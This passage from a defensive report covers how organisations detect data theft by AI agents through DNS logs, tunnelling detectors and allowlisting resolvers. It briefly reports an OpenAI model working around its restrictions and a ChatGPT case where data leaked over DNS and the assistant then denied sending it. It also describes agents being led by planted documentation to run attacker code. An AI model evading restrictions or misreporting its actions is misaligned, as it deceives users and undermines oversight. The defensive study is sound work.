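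An organisation that learns of an attack from outsiders may already have had the evidence. In many of its investigations, Palo Alto Networks found that the signs of the attack were already in the logs, but the victim's staff had to piece them together from several unconnected systems.

### Figures for AI tools

The best-documented figures specific to AI come from the 2025 IBM study. Breaches involving shadow AI (AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval) took a mean of 185 days to identify and 62 to contain, compared with 181 and 60 days for all breaches.

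The four-day difference is small and could easily be chance, because the delays vary widely and only about 20% of the 600 organisations, or roughly 120, reported a breach involving an unapproved AI tool. The category covers ordinary chatbots as well as agents, and the data did not necessarily leave through the tool. The organisations' own teams found 57% of these breaches, compared with 50% of breaches in general.

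Other companies have since made the figure sound worse. Vectra AI's *Shadow AI explained* gives a "247-day detection lag" for shadow AI, but 62 of those days came after the organisation had identified the breach. By coincidence, 247 days is also the total for all breaches in IBM's 2026 study, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

The Czech IT news site Computertrends reports a much larger difference. It says companies take an average of 239 days to discover a leak through AI tools and about 45 days to discover conventional exfiltration, and it attributes these figures to a study published by the firm ComSource. The article doesn't give the number of leaks, their dates or the method used to measure the delays, and it doesn't link to a source. No study with these figures appears to be publicly available.

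The comparison figure of 45 days doesn't match any of the main reports either. It is three times Mandiant's median and about a quarter of IBM's mean. The gap between ComSource's two figures, 194 days, equals IBM's mean time to identify a breach in 2024, but nothing in the article connects them. Because the article gives no sample or method, the 239-day figure can't support any conclusion about how long leaks through AI tools go unnoticed.

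The explanation given with the number is more plausible. Michal Štusák of ComSource attributes the delay to the problem described earlier, that a leak through an AI tool can look like normal use of it. That is a good reason to expect a long delay, but we can't infer from it whether the delay is 50 days or 500.

FIR Risk mentions simulations in which AI-assisted attacks reached exfiltration in 25 minutes. The simulations measured the attacker's speed, not how soon a victim would have noticed.

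### Which thefts the figures leave out

All of these statistics cover only thefts that somebody noticed. Suppose that 100 companies have data stolen and only 60 ever find out. If the median delay among those 60 is 14 days, then 30 companies noticed within two weeks, which is only 30% of the victims. The median for all 100 is the time at which the fiftieth company notices, which could be months later. If fewer than half ever notice, there is no median. Nobody knows what share of thefts goes unnoticed, so the published figures cannot be corrected for it.

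Dwell time can also rise because companies are getting better at detection. An intrusion enters the statistics only once it is discovered, and one found after two years adds a very long delay. Mandiant attributes the increase from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. In the same year, the share of victims that found the attack themselves rose from 43% to 52%, so the longer dwell time alone does not show that companies have become worse at detection.

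Even when a company discovers an old intrusion, it may not be able to tell when data first left. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives intruders hidden access through network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that the standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. The company could then know that the intruder had been there for a year, but not whether the theft happened in the first week or the last.

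The samples also depend on who hires the investigators. A company that stops a small theft within an hour probably won't pay an outside firm to look into it, which biases the published delays upward. Companies that can't afford help, or don't know they need it, are also missing, and their delays may be the longest of all. A change in the services a firm sells can also affect its statistics. Sophos recorded four times as many attempts to take over business email accounts as in the year before, and suspects the cause was a new option to hire its investigators by the hour.

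The publishers also have a commercial interest. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the kinds of security product that its study favours, but adds that this doesn't make the data wrong. Mandiant, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos also sell detection products or services. These companies have an incentive to emphasise how fast attackers are and how much monitoring helps, so their choice of headline figures, such as the speed of the fastest quarter of attacks, deserves more suspicion than the underlying case records.

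The most serious limitation of these samples for the question of AI agents is that the attackers were mostly people using familiar methods. Sophos verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its caseload, a deepfake video that the target reported before any harm was done. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Mandiant describes one case in which malware called QUIETVAULT used an AI command-line tool to help find and steal access tokens, but one case is not enough to calculate an average.

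IBM (2026) classes one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, which seems to contradict this. However, it reports that most of those involved deepfakes or AI-enabled malware, so the category is much broader than an agent working through a theft step by step. The standard of proof probably differs too, because IBM relies on what victims' staff report, whereas Sophos counts only verified cases and says it is almost impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email.

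The data are also old by the standards of AI. Verizon (2026) acknowledges that its latest report uses data from 2025 and predates the newest frontier models. Attackers who now use more capable agents might steal data faster than these figures suggest. Sophos expects that attackers in a hurry may be more noticeable than they intend, so these attackers would not necessarily be harder to detect.

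## What DNS lookups reveal about agent traffic

In the example of the customer list, the resolver logged a lookup for an unfamiliar site at 02:14 on Monday, but nobody used that record until the next afternoon. Lookups are an obvious place to search for agents because almost every device on a network makes them and one resolver can log them all. But a log line contains little more than a time, a network address and a name. To use it as evidence, an organisation has to find out which device and program made the lookup, what the name belongs to, and whether that program normally contacts it.

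### From a log line to an agent

NIST's current official guidance, *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), recommends keeping both live and historical DNS logs and linking them to an organisation's other logs. Logging every lookup can slow a busy resolver, so the guide lets organisations remove lookups of domains they know to be safe before sending the log to the SIEM, as long as they keep a complete copy. This filtering needs care with agents, because a team might well count its model provider or code-hosting site as safe, and an agent can send company files to either.

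The address in a log line identifies a device only temporarily, because most office networks lend addresses through a service called DHCP and a laptop may have a different one tomorrow. The guide therefore advises keeping a history of these loans. Without it, an investigator looking at a suspicious lookup from last month may find that three laptops have used the address since. The organisation also needs a log close to the devices if a local server passes lookups on to a cloud resolver, because the cloud log may show only the local server's address.

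A resolver doesn't receive the name of the program that made a DNS query, so that detail has to come from the endpoint. On Windows, Microsoft's monitoring tool Sysmon can record each query with the name of the program that made it. Splunk's *Windows AI Platform DNS Query*, a ready-made rule for Splunk's SIEM, searches these records for lookups of a Hugging Face domain by Python, PowerShell and a few other programs. Hugging Face hosts AI models. The rule is off by default, and Splunk warns that researchers, engineers and administrators may trigger it with legitimate scripts.

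The program's name often doesn't identify the agent. A home-made agent may be a few dozen lines of Python, and the record will show only that Python made the query. Sysmon also logs when each program starts and what started it, which lets an analyst trace the query back to an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) suggests a rule that flags a program when it looks up an AI service and then opens a command shell. Such a program may be talking to a model and can act on the machine.

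The next step is to match the name against a list. The catalogue that Canale and Soulis compiled has 184 entries of domains and address ranges. It covers model providers, resellers that offer many models through one address, and services that agents use as tools, such as rented browsers and hosted tool servers. Cisco's *Understanding AI usage across the network* describes two ways of matching, both used by analysts at a Cisco conference in Amsterdam in 2026. They first searched the DNS logs for everything that Cisco's product had categorised as generative AI, which turned up lesser-known services. They then used a short hand-made table of domains to count the users of each well-known tool.

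Finally, the organisation compares the domain name with those the same agent has contacted before. For some agents, that list is very short. Pye, in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, intercepted the traffic of seven coding agents between July and September 2025 while they did the same tasks. Apart from sites the tasks required, OpenAI's Codex contacted only one domain, and Google's Gemini CLI sent almost all its requests to a single domain. Those products have changed since, so an organisation would have to repeat the measurement with the versions it uses.

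### Three lookups from one laptop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a feature to a program. The log lines below are invented.

| Time | Device | Program | Name looked up | Age of domain | Earlier lookups from this laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Laptop 17 | Coding agent | api.model.example | 6 years | Every working day |
| 10:02:48 | Laptop 17 | Package installer | packages.example | 15 years | Most days |
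| 10:02:53 | Laptop 17 | Python | sync-cache.example | 2 days | None |

The resolver supplied only the times, the names and an address. The company added the device from its DHCP records, the program from Sysmon and the domain's age from registration data. It filled in the last column from its own older logs.

The lookup at 10:02:11 is the agent contacting its model provider. At 10:02:48 it fetches a package, a bundle of ready-made code, from a public registry. An analyst would have no reason to investigate either lookup. Five seconds later, Python looks up a domain that nobody in the company has contacted before and that did not exist last week. The new package most likely contains code that contacts the domain during installation.

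This could be a theft, but the package's maintainer might have moved a download server to a new domain that week. The analyst would check which package the agent had installed and what files Python had opened, then look for the connection in the firewall log. If the laptop received 40 megabytes and sent 3 kilobytes, the connection was probably a download, but a small upload doesn't rule out a theft because 3 kilobytes is more than enough for a password or an access key.

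### How much each signal is worth

A DNS lookup for an AI service suggests that somebody is using AI, but little else. At the Amsterdam conference, more than 11,000 devices looked up ChatGPT's domains. DNSFilter's *The AI Tools Your DNS Can't See* reports that requests for generative AI on the company's network rose from about 432 million in April 2025 to more than 2.86 billion in April 2026. If every such request triggered an alert, a security team would have far too many to review.

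Knowing the name of the remote service helps to tell agents from ordinary automation, which is hard to do from behaviour alone. Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents on a Windows laptop, along with three "behavioural twins", which were the same scripts connected to a non-AI service. Two rules based only on connections and command shells flagged all three twins as agents. The detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of the twins, and it found all 12 agents in most of its runs. The test used one machine, and the researchers had corrected the detector after seeing earlier results, so the test doesn't show how accurate such a detector would be in a real company.

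The list can also be out of date or identify the wrong company. When Pye chose an Anthropic model in Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, all the prompts went through a JetBrains domain. A list containing only the big model providers would not have included that domain.

Lookups of AI providers' domain names are much more useful as a signal on machines where the company has approved no agent. On an office laptop, a lookup may mean very little, because DNSFilter points out that browsers look up sites in advance that the user never opens, and that background tabs generate lookups too. Those explanations don't apply to a payroll server. If it looks up a model provider even once, somebody has probably installed a shadow agent, meaning one that the security team doesn't know about, or an intruder is running one. The signal produces few false alarms because these machines normally make almost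 no such lookups, but to use it the company needs a reliable record of where its approved agents run.

A *newly registered* domain is one registered recently, usually within the last few days or weeks. A *first-seen* domain is one that the organisation, or one of its agents, has not contacted before, even if the domain is twenty years old. The two signals catch different thefts. Pye told the agents to upload a test report to a public file-sharing site, and Junie, Gemini CLI, Codex and Claude Code all did so, generally after the user approved a command. A rule about new registrations would have missed the uploads because the site was already established, but a record of what each agent normally contacts could have helped catch them.

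Agents can end up at newly registered domains by following documentation that refers to them. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of 8,265 files that large companies had published on their websites for AI systems to read. In 120 of them, each on a different site, researchers found references to code packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact came within an hour. An attacker could have done the same, and a well-behaved agent following a reputable company's documentation would have run the attacker's code. The domain's recent registration could have revealed the attack.

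Most new domains are harmless, though. Chiao and Gibbs, who work for a company that sells domain data, acknowledge that legitimate services also start on new domains, and recommend checking the hosting provider and the history of the network address as well. Combining signals cuts the number of alerts sharply. In an invented example, a company's devices contact 3,000 first-seen domains a day. If 5% of those are less than a month old, 150 remain. If 2% of those lookups come from programs that an agent started, an analyst has three to examine, but the company can only filter this way if it records which program made each lookup. Each extra condition also excludes some thefts, such as an upload to an older domain.

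How useful a first-seen domain is as a warning sign also depends on the agent's job. If a coding agent normally contacts five domains, a sixth is worth investigating, but an agent that researches suppliers on the web will contact new sites all day as part of its normal work.

Timing is the weakest of these signals. In TechNode Global, a sales director at Infoblox, a DNS security company, recommends looking for sudden surges of lookups to an AI domain and for lookups at perfectly regular intervals while the employee is asleep, but gives no data. Update checkers and backup programs also work at regular intervals through the night, and the regularity may come from DNS itself. Canale and Soulis found that DNS answers for OpenAI's service expire after at most 60 seconds. If an agent opened a new connection every five seconds, the laptop would need a fresh lookup only about once a minute, so the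 log would show the expiry time rather than the agent's pace.

Surges can also have innocent causes. When Pye blocked the domain where Gemini CLI sends usage statistics, the program made over a hundred extra attempts to reach it. A security team that saw this traffic after blocking the domain might think the agent had gone wrong, when the block had caused the surge.

*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 agent sessions and found bursts of traffic near the start of each step. When Claude Code fetched a web page, it produced new DNS lookups, but when it searched the web, nearly all the traffic went to the model's servers, which did the searching. A company could therefore see the pages the agent opened but not the searches that led to them.

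Li and colleagues also tested whether 13 existing methods could pick out malicious sessions from the size, direction and timing of packets, with the destination addresses hidden. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 test sessions were harmless. Seven methods found fewer than half of the 20 malicious sessions. Another, Deep Fingerprinting, found 17 and wrongly flagged two harmless sessions. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless sessions a day would get more than 100 false alerts daily. The malicious sessions involved writing attack code and attacking a practice website, so the results may not apply to data theft.

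### Is a lookup the earliest sign?

Companies that sell DNS products often describe lookups as an early sign of what an AI agent is doing. Chiao and Gibbs call the lookup the "earliest observable signal" of what an agent intends to explore. Infoblox more cautiously calls lookups one of the earliest places to see what a company's AI is doing. The NIST guide also says that DNS can often stop incidents earlier than other systems, but two of its three authors work for Infoblox, so this is not independent support.

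The DNS lookup comes before the connection and is usually the earliest sign on the network. The endpoint may hold earlier evidence, such as the tool call and the file read in the customer-list example. If hidden instructions misled the agent, it received those instructions even earlier.

A DNS lookup normally comes only a fraction of a second before the connection, which the firewall can log as it happens. That head start makes no practical difference if both logs go to a SIEM that searches them on a schedule. By default, Splunk's rule runs every hour and searches the period from 70 minutes to 10 minutes before each run. The rule therefore can't find a lookup until 10 to 70 minutes after it happens, or 40 minutes on average. A rule on the same schedule would find the 10:02:53 lookup at 11:00, 57 minutes later.

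The company gains time from the lookup only if the resolver acts on it. Protective DNS uses a resolver that checks names against security policies and blocks some of them. Rose and colleagues recommend it wherever technically feasible. The resolver typically replies that a blocked name does not exist, so no connection begins. It can also log the refusal and send it to the SIEM, so the company learns of the blocked attempt.

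A protective resolver can refuse names on a list of known malicious domains, but a domain that an attacker registered two days ago may not be on any list yet. The resolver can also refuse all new domains, which would have stopped the lookup of sync-cache.example but would break some legitimate services. For an agent with a short baseline, the company can refuse every name it has not approved. This would suit a coding agent that needs a model provider, a package registry and a code-hosting site, but it would make a web-research agent useless.

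An agent may also keep trying after a refusal, as the OpenAI model that worked around its restrictions showed. An organisation should therefore review the whole session when an agent's lookup is refused, especially if the agent then looks up other unfamiliar names. It should also check what happens when the protective service is unavailable, because some networks then fall back on an ordinary resolver that refuses nothing. Rose and colleagues advise keeping a local protective resolver for that situation.

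### What the resolver's log leaves out

**Content and volume.** A DNS lookup is the same whether the program then sends one line of text or an entire database. Thieves can also hide data in the lookups themselves, which the next section covers. Pye found that most of Claude Code's requests to its model were 200 to 300 kilobytes, because each one repeated the whole history of the session. Many such requests can follow a single lookup. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* describes how a security researcher passed the coding agent Grok Build's traffic through a proxy and found that it was uploading a project's entire tracked code, with its full history, to a storage service run by Google. A DNS log could have shown the name of the storage service but not that a whole codebase had gone there. A company can match lookups with the byte counts in firewall logs to see how much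 was sent, and use DLP or a decrypting proxy where it needs to know what left.

A device stores the answer to a DNS lookup for a period that the domain's owner sets, and doesn't query again until that period ends. The NIST guide recommends between 30 minutes and a day for most records. If an agent looks up a site at 9:00 and the answer is valid for a day, it can upload files at 17:00 without adding a line to the resolver's log. The number of lookups therefore doesn't show how many transfers took place, and a search of the log around the time of a theft may find nothing. An investigator should search at least a day further back and use firewall records to find the connections themselves.

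Tools that inspect a device's stored DNS answers can miss lookups whose answers expire quickly. In the tests by Canale and Soulis, the name of a provider on shared servers remained available for only one to five minutes, and the detector missed the OpenAI agent in two of five runs because the answer had expired before the first scan. The detector is designed to scan once an hour. Recording each query as it happens, as Sysmon does, avoids the problem but produces far more data.

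Agents have good reasons to contact code-hosting sites, cloud storage and Hugging Face. A dishonest employee could upload a file to a personal account on a service the company also uses for work, and the DNS lookup would be the same as for a legitimate upload. To tell the two apart, the company would need the service's audit log, which covers only the company's accounts, or a proxy that can decrypt the traffic and identify the account in use. The company could block the domain instead, but only if nobody there needs it.

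**Connections without a lookup.** A program that already has a numerical address doesn't need DNS. The firewall still records the connection, and the company can compare the firewall's log with the addresses its resolver has recently given out. A connection to any other address is unusual enough to investigate, although some legitimate software also connects this way. If the address belongs to an AI provider, the company may be able to identify the provider from the address alone. Anthropic publishes the address ranges reserved for its service, and Canale and Soulis used these to recognise agents whose lookups had expired. This doesn't work for providers on shared servers, because the same address may also serve unrelated websites.

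**Encrypted DNS to an outside resolver.** If a laptop sends encrypted queries to the organisation's own resolver, the resolver decrypts them and can log them. The United States government requires its civilian agencies to encrypt DNS in this way wherever their systems support it. Control D's *Shadow IT Discovery with DNS Analytics*, from a company that sells DNS filtering, acknowledges that queries sent to someone else's resolver never reach the customer's own and so remain invisible. Some browsers and applications have their own DNS software and can send queries to an outside resolver without changing the laptop's settings.

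Rose and colleagues advise allowing only approved resolvers to send DNS traffic out of the network. A firewall can easily enforce this for ordinary DNS and two of the encrypted kinds by blocking the port numbers reserved for them. DNS over HTTPS is harder to block because it uses the same port as ordinary web traffic. For this, they recommend refusing lookups for the names of known outside resolvers, blocking those resolvers' addresses where they serve no other purpose, and using device-management software to stop employees from changing the settings. These measures depend on knowing which resolvers exist, so lookups can still reach an unlisted one. The firewall will log the connection, but it will look like any other encrypted web connection.

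A laptop on a home network normally uses the home provider's resolver, so the company's log has no record of its lookups during that time. The guide's remedy is to connect the laptop securely to the company's network or to an approved cloud resolver. Control D sells a program that records a device's lookups on any network. Control D also warns customers to turn on full logging before they need it, because they can't investigate an old incident without records from that time.

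DNSFilter says that locally installed AI applications produce little or no recognisable DNS traffic, which supports its case for a product that monitors the device itself. This is right for a model that runs entirely on the laptop. It is doubtful for a desktop application that uses a model in the cloud, because the application still has to look up its provider's domain, and Pye's locally installed coding agents contacted easily recognisable domains. Running the model locally hides only the traffic between the agent and the model. If the agent then uploads a customer list to a website, it normally still has to look up that website. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers makes its lookups there, so the customer's resolver has no record of them.

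## Detecting data carried inside DNS lookups

DNS tunnelling puts the stolen data inside the lookups and replies, rather than using them only to find where to send it. The resolver's log can therefore contain the data, usually in encoded form.

### Why lookups get through when other traffic can't

Suppose a company runs an agent on a server, and its firewall blocks every connection from that server to the internet. Programs on the server still need to find other machines by name, so the company lets them use its DNS resolver. When a program looks up login.example.com and the resolver has no stored answer, the resolver sends the whole name to a name server that the owner of example.com controls. If a program replaced "login" with a password, the owner would receive the password. The server would have made no outside connection, because the company's resolver passed the message on. The owner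 can also send text back in the reply.

A full domain name can't exceed 255 bytes, so anything much longer than a password or a key takes many lookups. This is slower than an upload but can still do great damage. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017) describes how malware called FrameworkPOS used lookups to take the details of 56 million payment cards from the American retailer Home Depot over six months in 2014, an average of more than three cards a second.

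Some legitimate software also sends data through DNS lookups. Antivirus programs look up names that contain a suspicious file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, so that the vendor can check the file. A detector can therefore raise a false alarm even when it correctly identifies a domain that receives data through DNS.

### What detectors measure

One strange name is weak evidence, so most detectors group lookups by time window, such as an hour, and by registered domain, so that a.example.com and b.example.com both count towards example.com. Grouping by domain also shows the company which domain to block. Nadler and colleagues point out that refusing lookups for one malicious domain stops the leak without cutting off the person whose computer made them.

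The most useful measurement is the number of distinct subdomains, the parts of names in front of the registered domain. A normal website reuses the same few names, but a thief needs a new one for each piece of data, partly because the resolver answers repeated lookups from memory instead of passing them on. Detectors also measure the number of lookups and the average length of the names, since longer names can carry more data. Nadler and colleagues also use the type of record requested and the share of each name that is a recognisable English word.

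Another common measurement is character entropy, which is higher when a name uses many different characters about equally often:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the name that one character makes up, and the sum covers every different character in the name. The ordinary name "customer-service" has 16 characters. The letter e appears three times, c, s and r appear twice each, and seven other characters appear once:

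H = 3/16 × log₂(16/3) + 3 × 2/16 × log₂(8) + 7 × 1/16 × log₂(16) ≈ 3.33 bits

In the random-looking name "k7q2xv9mf4tz8bw3", no character repeats, so each has a share of 1/16 and H = log₂(16) = 4 bits.

The gap is limited because a 16-character name can't score above 4 bits, however random it is. It widens if the detector joins all the names for a domain before calculating the score. Random text that draws equally on 32 characters approaches 5 bits as it gets longer, while a hundred copies of "customer-service" still score 3.33.

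An organisation shouldn't copy an entropy threshold from a published study. Nadler and colleagues report that less than 5% of clean traffic scored above 3.0, but *Improving DNS Exfiltration Detection via Transformer Pretraining* (Tomić, Cvetanović and Tadić, 2026) found a mean of 3.33 bits in a large collection of subdomains from the public web. The two studies used different collections of names and may also have used different logarithm bases, since Nadler and colleagues' 2017 formula doesn't specify one.

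The figures below are invented and show three domains over one hour.

| Measurement | Online shop | Antivirus service | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 900 | 400 | 200 |
| Distinct subdomains | 6 | 380 | 200 |
| Average subdomain length | 9 characters | 40 characters | 165 characters |
| Entropy of the joined names | 3.4 bits | 4.0 bits | 4.9 bits |

A rule based on the number of lookups would flag the shop first. Counting distinct subdomains avoids flagging the shop but flags the antivirus service before the theft. The length and entropy of the names separate all three in this example, but some security products use much longer names, so organisations usually also keep a list of services they know to be harmless.

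### Catching slow thefts

Early detectors looked for tunnelling tools that people use to browse the web through DNS, for example to avoid paying for hotel Wi-Fi. These tools generate heavy traffic, so they are much easier to distinguish from normal lookups than malware that sends one card number at a time.

Nadler and colleagues tested a detector on a week of lookups from resolvers run by Akamai, a company that delivers web content. The resolvers served at least 100,000 people and handled about 35 million lookups an hour. The researchers added traffic from two tunnelling tools and from simulations of two pieces of malware, FrameworkPOS and Denis. They trained the detector on the first day's traffic, which they presumed was clean. The detector used an isolation forest, which splits data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each domain from the rest, with unusual domains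 needing fewer.

The detector caught both tunnelling tools and both pieces of malware. It also flagged 18 harmless domains in six days, 12 of which belonged to security services. After two days it produced at most one new false alarm a day. Two earlier methods caught both tunnelling tools but neither piece of malware.

The detector ran once an hour on the previous six hours of lookups. A theft could go undetected for up to six hours, although the detector caught both pieces of malware within the first hour. To save computing time, it ignored any domain with fewer than ten subdomains in the six-hour window. Ten names of 255 bytes hold about 2,500 bytes, enough for dozens of passwords.

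A company can notice a theft sooner by running the detector more often, or catch slower thefts by having it look further back, but both require more storage and processing. Nadler and colleagues suggest that a hotel checking for unpaid Wi-Fi use could run the detector every minute on the last ten minutes of lookups, while a network of shop tills could run it every hour on the last ten hours.

### Detection on the resolver itself

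A resolver can detect exfiltration without waiting for logs and scheduled rules by measuring queries as it answers them. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2023) describes a detector light enough to do this. It adds up the lengths of the distinct subdomains under each domain over 120 seconds and raises an alert when the total passes a threshold. In the paper's tests, using entropy instead of length gave worse results.

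Storing every name would take too much memory, so the detector keeps only a running estimate for up to 1,000 domains. In one test it used about 1.6 megabytes of memory and processed roughly 600,000 lookups a second, compared with about 13,000 for the 2017 method on the same machine.

In another test, the researchers used six days of lookups from about 115,000 devices and added simulated thefts to 1,300 of them. The table shows the false alarms from the version of the test that used a tunnelling tool called Iodine. The last column shows how much data could leave in one window without an alert, calculated as the threshold multiplied by 120 seconds.

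| Threshold | Harmless devices flagged in six days | Possible loss per window without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 bytes a second | 434 | 84 bytes |
| 5 bytes a second | 120 | 600 bytes |
| 65 bytes a second | 43 | 7,800 bytes |
| 275 bytes a second | 0 | 33,000 bytes |

Ozery and colleagues say the most sensitive setting would raise an alert before a thief had taken more than about three 40-byte card numbers. The least sensitive setting produced no false alarms, but a thief could send out a 20,000-byte file within two minutes without reaching its threshold.

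The detector caught every device running Iodine at all four settings. The paper also reports that it caught 92% of the devices running Denis at the 275-byte threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the design. Denis made one lookup every 1.5 seconds, so even names of the maximum length would amount to only 170 bytes a second. The reported detection rates for slow thefts at the higher thresholds may therefore be overstated.

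The false-alarm figures from real traffic are more convincing. Ozery and colleagues collected 255 billion lookups from 753 organisations over three weeks in 2023, and tested their detector on the last 13 days with a threshold of 6 bytes a second. It flagged 17 domains, 15 of them false alarms. Of the other two, one belonged to a security company that simulates thefts for its customers and one to a VPN provider whose service can tunnel through DNS. The 2017 method found the same two domains but raised 31 false alarms.

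Fifteen false alarms among 753 organisations in 13 days is about one per organisation every 650 days, far fewer than the detectors of hijacked agents discussed earlier would produce. Most organisations could investigate every alert. But the test provides little evidence of how many real thefts the detector would miss, because nobody knew how many the traffic contained.

The low false-alarm rate also depends on two lists of exempt domains. One contains the million most popular domains on the web. The other contains every domain that the detector flags during a trial period, which Ozery and colleagues recommend running for at least an hour. They assume that almost no theft occurs during the trial. If an agent is already leaking data then, the domain receiving it goes on the exempt list and later lookups to that domain raise no alert.

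### Judging one name at a time

A detector that judges each name separately doesn't have to wait for a pattern to build up. Tomić and colleagues trained such a detector using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. Their data combined a 24-hour log from a Serbian internet provider with artificial theft traffic. The model first practised filling in missing characters in subdomains from the log, which taught it what they normally look like. It then learned from labelled examples to tell harmless names from malicious ones.

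At a setting intended to flag 0.1% of harmless names, the model caught 99.3% of the malicious ones. Without the first stage of training, it caught 98.5%. The data contained about 590,000 distinct names, so at that 0.1% rate one day's traffic would produce more than 500 false alerts if each flagged name raised one. The malicious names used in training and testing came from the same artificial traffic, so the result may not hold for a tool the model wasn't trained on.

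The paper reports no detection delay. A resolver could in principle use such a model to refuse the first lookup of a theft, but results from an earlier single-name detector show that this is difficult. Ozery and colleagues calculated that that detector would raise over 40,000 false alerts a week on a large network if it flagged 1% of harmless traffic. When they tuned it to flag one harmless device in 100,000, it missed every device infected with FrameworkPOS or Denis.

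All these methods require the company to see the names being looked up, which it can't do if its laptops use DNS over HTTPS with an outside resolver. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (Elaoumari, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Kent, examines what a defender can still detect from other features of the encrypted traffic, such as the timing and volume of packets. It compares three machine-learning classifiers with a set of fixed thresholds and includes a public toolkit for repeating the tests.

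Elaoumari warns that laboratory tests often use similar amounts of harmless and malicious traffic, so high accuracy in them can hide the false-alarm problem described earlier. The dissertation's goal is to detect thefts at useful speeds, or at least to force thieves to go so slowly that the theft isn't worthwhile. Slowing thieves down might protect a large database, but it wouldn't protect a password, which is short enough to steal slowly.

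### How much leaves before an alert

Suppose each lookup carries 100 bytes. A 20,000-byte file then takes 200 lookups. If a rule fires at the 50th distinct name, 5,000 bytes have already gone, a quarter of the file. The loss continues until somebody or something blocks the domain:

bytes lost = b × min(N, k + r × d)

where b is the number of bytes per lookup, N the number of lookups that the whole file needs, k the number of names that triggers the rule, r the number of lookups a second and d the delay in seconds between the trigger and the block. With three lookups a second, the results are:

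| Delay before the block | Lookups sent | Bytes lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5,000 |
| 10 seconds | 80 | 8,000 |
| 50 seconds or more | 200 | 20,000, the whole file |

An analyst who opens the alert after 20 minutes will learn about the theft but won't save any of this file. Making the rule more sensitive doesn't help if the response is slow. Halving the trigger to 25 names would save 2,500 bytes if the block were immediate, but nothing if it came a minute later. A company that wants to limit the loss should let the resolver block the domain automatically and accept that the resolver will sometimes block a legitimate service.

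A 40-byte access key fits in a single lookup, so a rule that triggers only after 50 distinct names would miss it. Even the most sensitive setting that Ozery and colleagues tested would normally allow 84 bytes to leave in two minutes. The number of bytes is also a poor guide to the harm, because one key may give access to an entire customer database.

A rule that flags domains the company has never looked up before could catch that single lookup, but the key would already have left the network. The company could still prevent most of the damage by cancelling the key before anyone used it. If no rule flagged the lookup, the first sign might be a stranger logging in with the key, or using a canary token (a planted fake credential) that the agent had taken along with the key.

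### Answering only approved names

A resolver can stop a key from leaving in a single DNS lookup only by refusing the query before forwarding it. If it forwards the query and blocks only the reply, the domain's owner has already received the key.

An allowlisting resolver refuses every unapproved name from the first lookup, whether or not the name looks random, so it protects a 40-byte key as well as a large file. For an agent that only analyses files on a closed server, the list might contain a few internal names and no public ones.

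Restricting DNS to a list of approved names takes ongoing work, because somebody has to keep the list up to date. Nadler and colleagues also warn that restricting DNS can cut off legitimate services. If a company has 200 agents that each need one new name a week, and checking a request takes 10 minutes, the company spends about 33 hours a week on approvals, which is nearly a full-time job. Agents may also sit idle while they wait. There is much less work if most agents share one short list, and a company can save the strictest rules for agents that handle its most sensitive data.

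Approving whole domains takes less work than approving exact names, but it weakens the protection because any text can then appear in front of an approved domain. Sometimes there is no alternative, as with an antivirus product that puts a different fingerprint in every lookup. The company then has to trust whoever controls the domain, which is easier with a single vendor than with a service where any customer can set up a subdomain.

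Refused lookups can also point to attempted tunnelling. Refusals should be uncommon once the list covers everything an agent needs. A single refusal may come from a software update or an agent guessing at a web address, but refusals for fifty different names under one unfamiliar domain suggest attempted tunnelling. Because the resolver has passed none of those lookups on, the security team can take 20 minutes to open the alert without losing more data by this route.

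### Three cases from 2026

Companies often run an agent's code in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the code from reaching anything outside it. In three cases made public in 2026, the sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections but still let DNS lookups out.

The first gap was in ChatGPT's environment for running code and analysing data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user gave a customised "personal doctor" version of ChatGPT a file of laboratory results. The researchers' server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. The user saw no warning, and when asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere.

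Check Point reported the problem to OpenAI, which said it had already identified the underlying cause itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point doesn't say when either company first noticed the flaw, so the case doesn't show how long detection took. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there is no evidence of malicious use. Customers probably couldn't have checked for such use in their own DNS logs, because the lookups came from OpenAI's systems.

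The second case concerns AgentCore, an AWS service for building and running agents. AWS had said that the sandbox mode of its code-running tool provided "complete isolation with no external access". Unit 42, the research and incident-response group at Palo Alto Networks, found that code in the sandbox could exchange data with an outside server through DNS. Unit 42 told AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS replied the next day that it was investigating. On 28 January 2026, AWS clarified its position and committed to changes.

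AWS then corrected its documentation to say that the sandbox can perform DNS lookups. For complete isolation, AWS recommends running the tool in a private network that the customer controls, where the customer can add a DNS firewall to filter lookups by domain. On 14 February AWS also changed the default settings for new agents, but this addressed a separate weakness in how the service protected agents' credentials.

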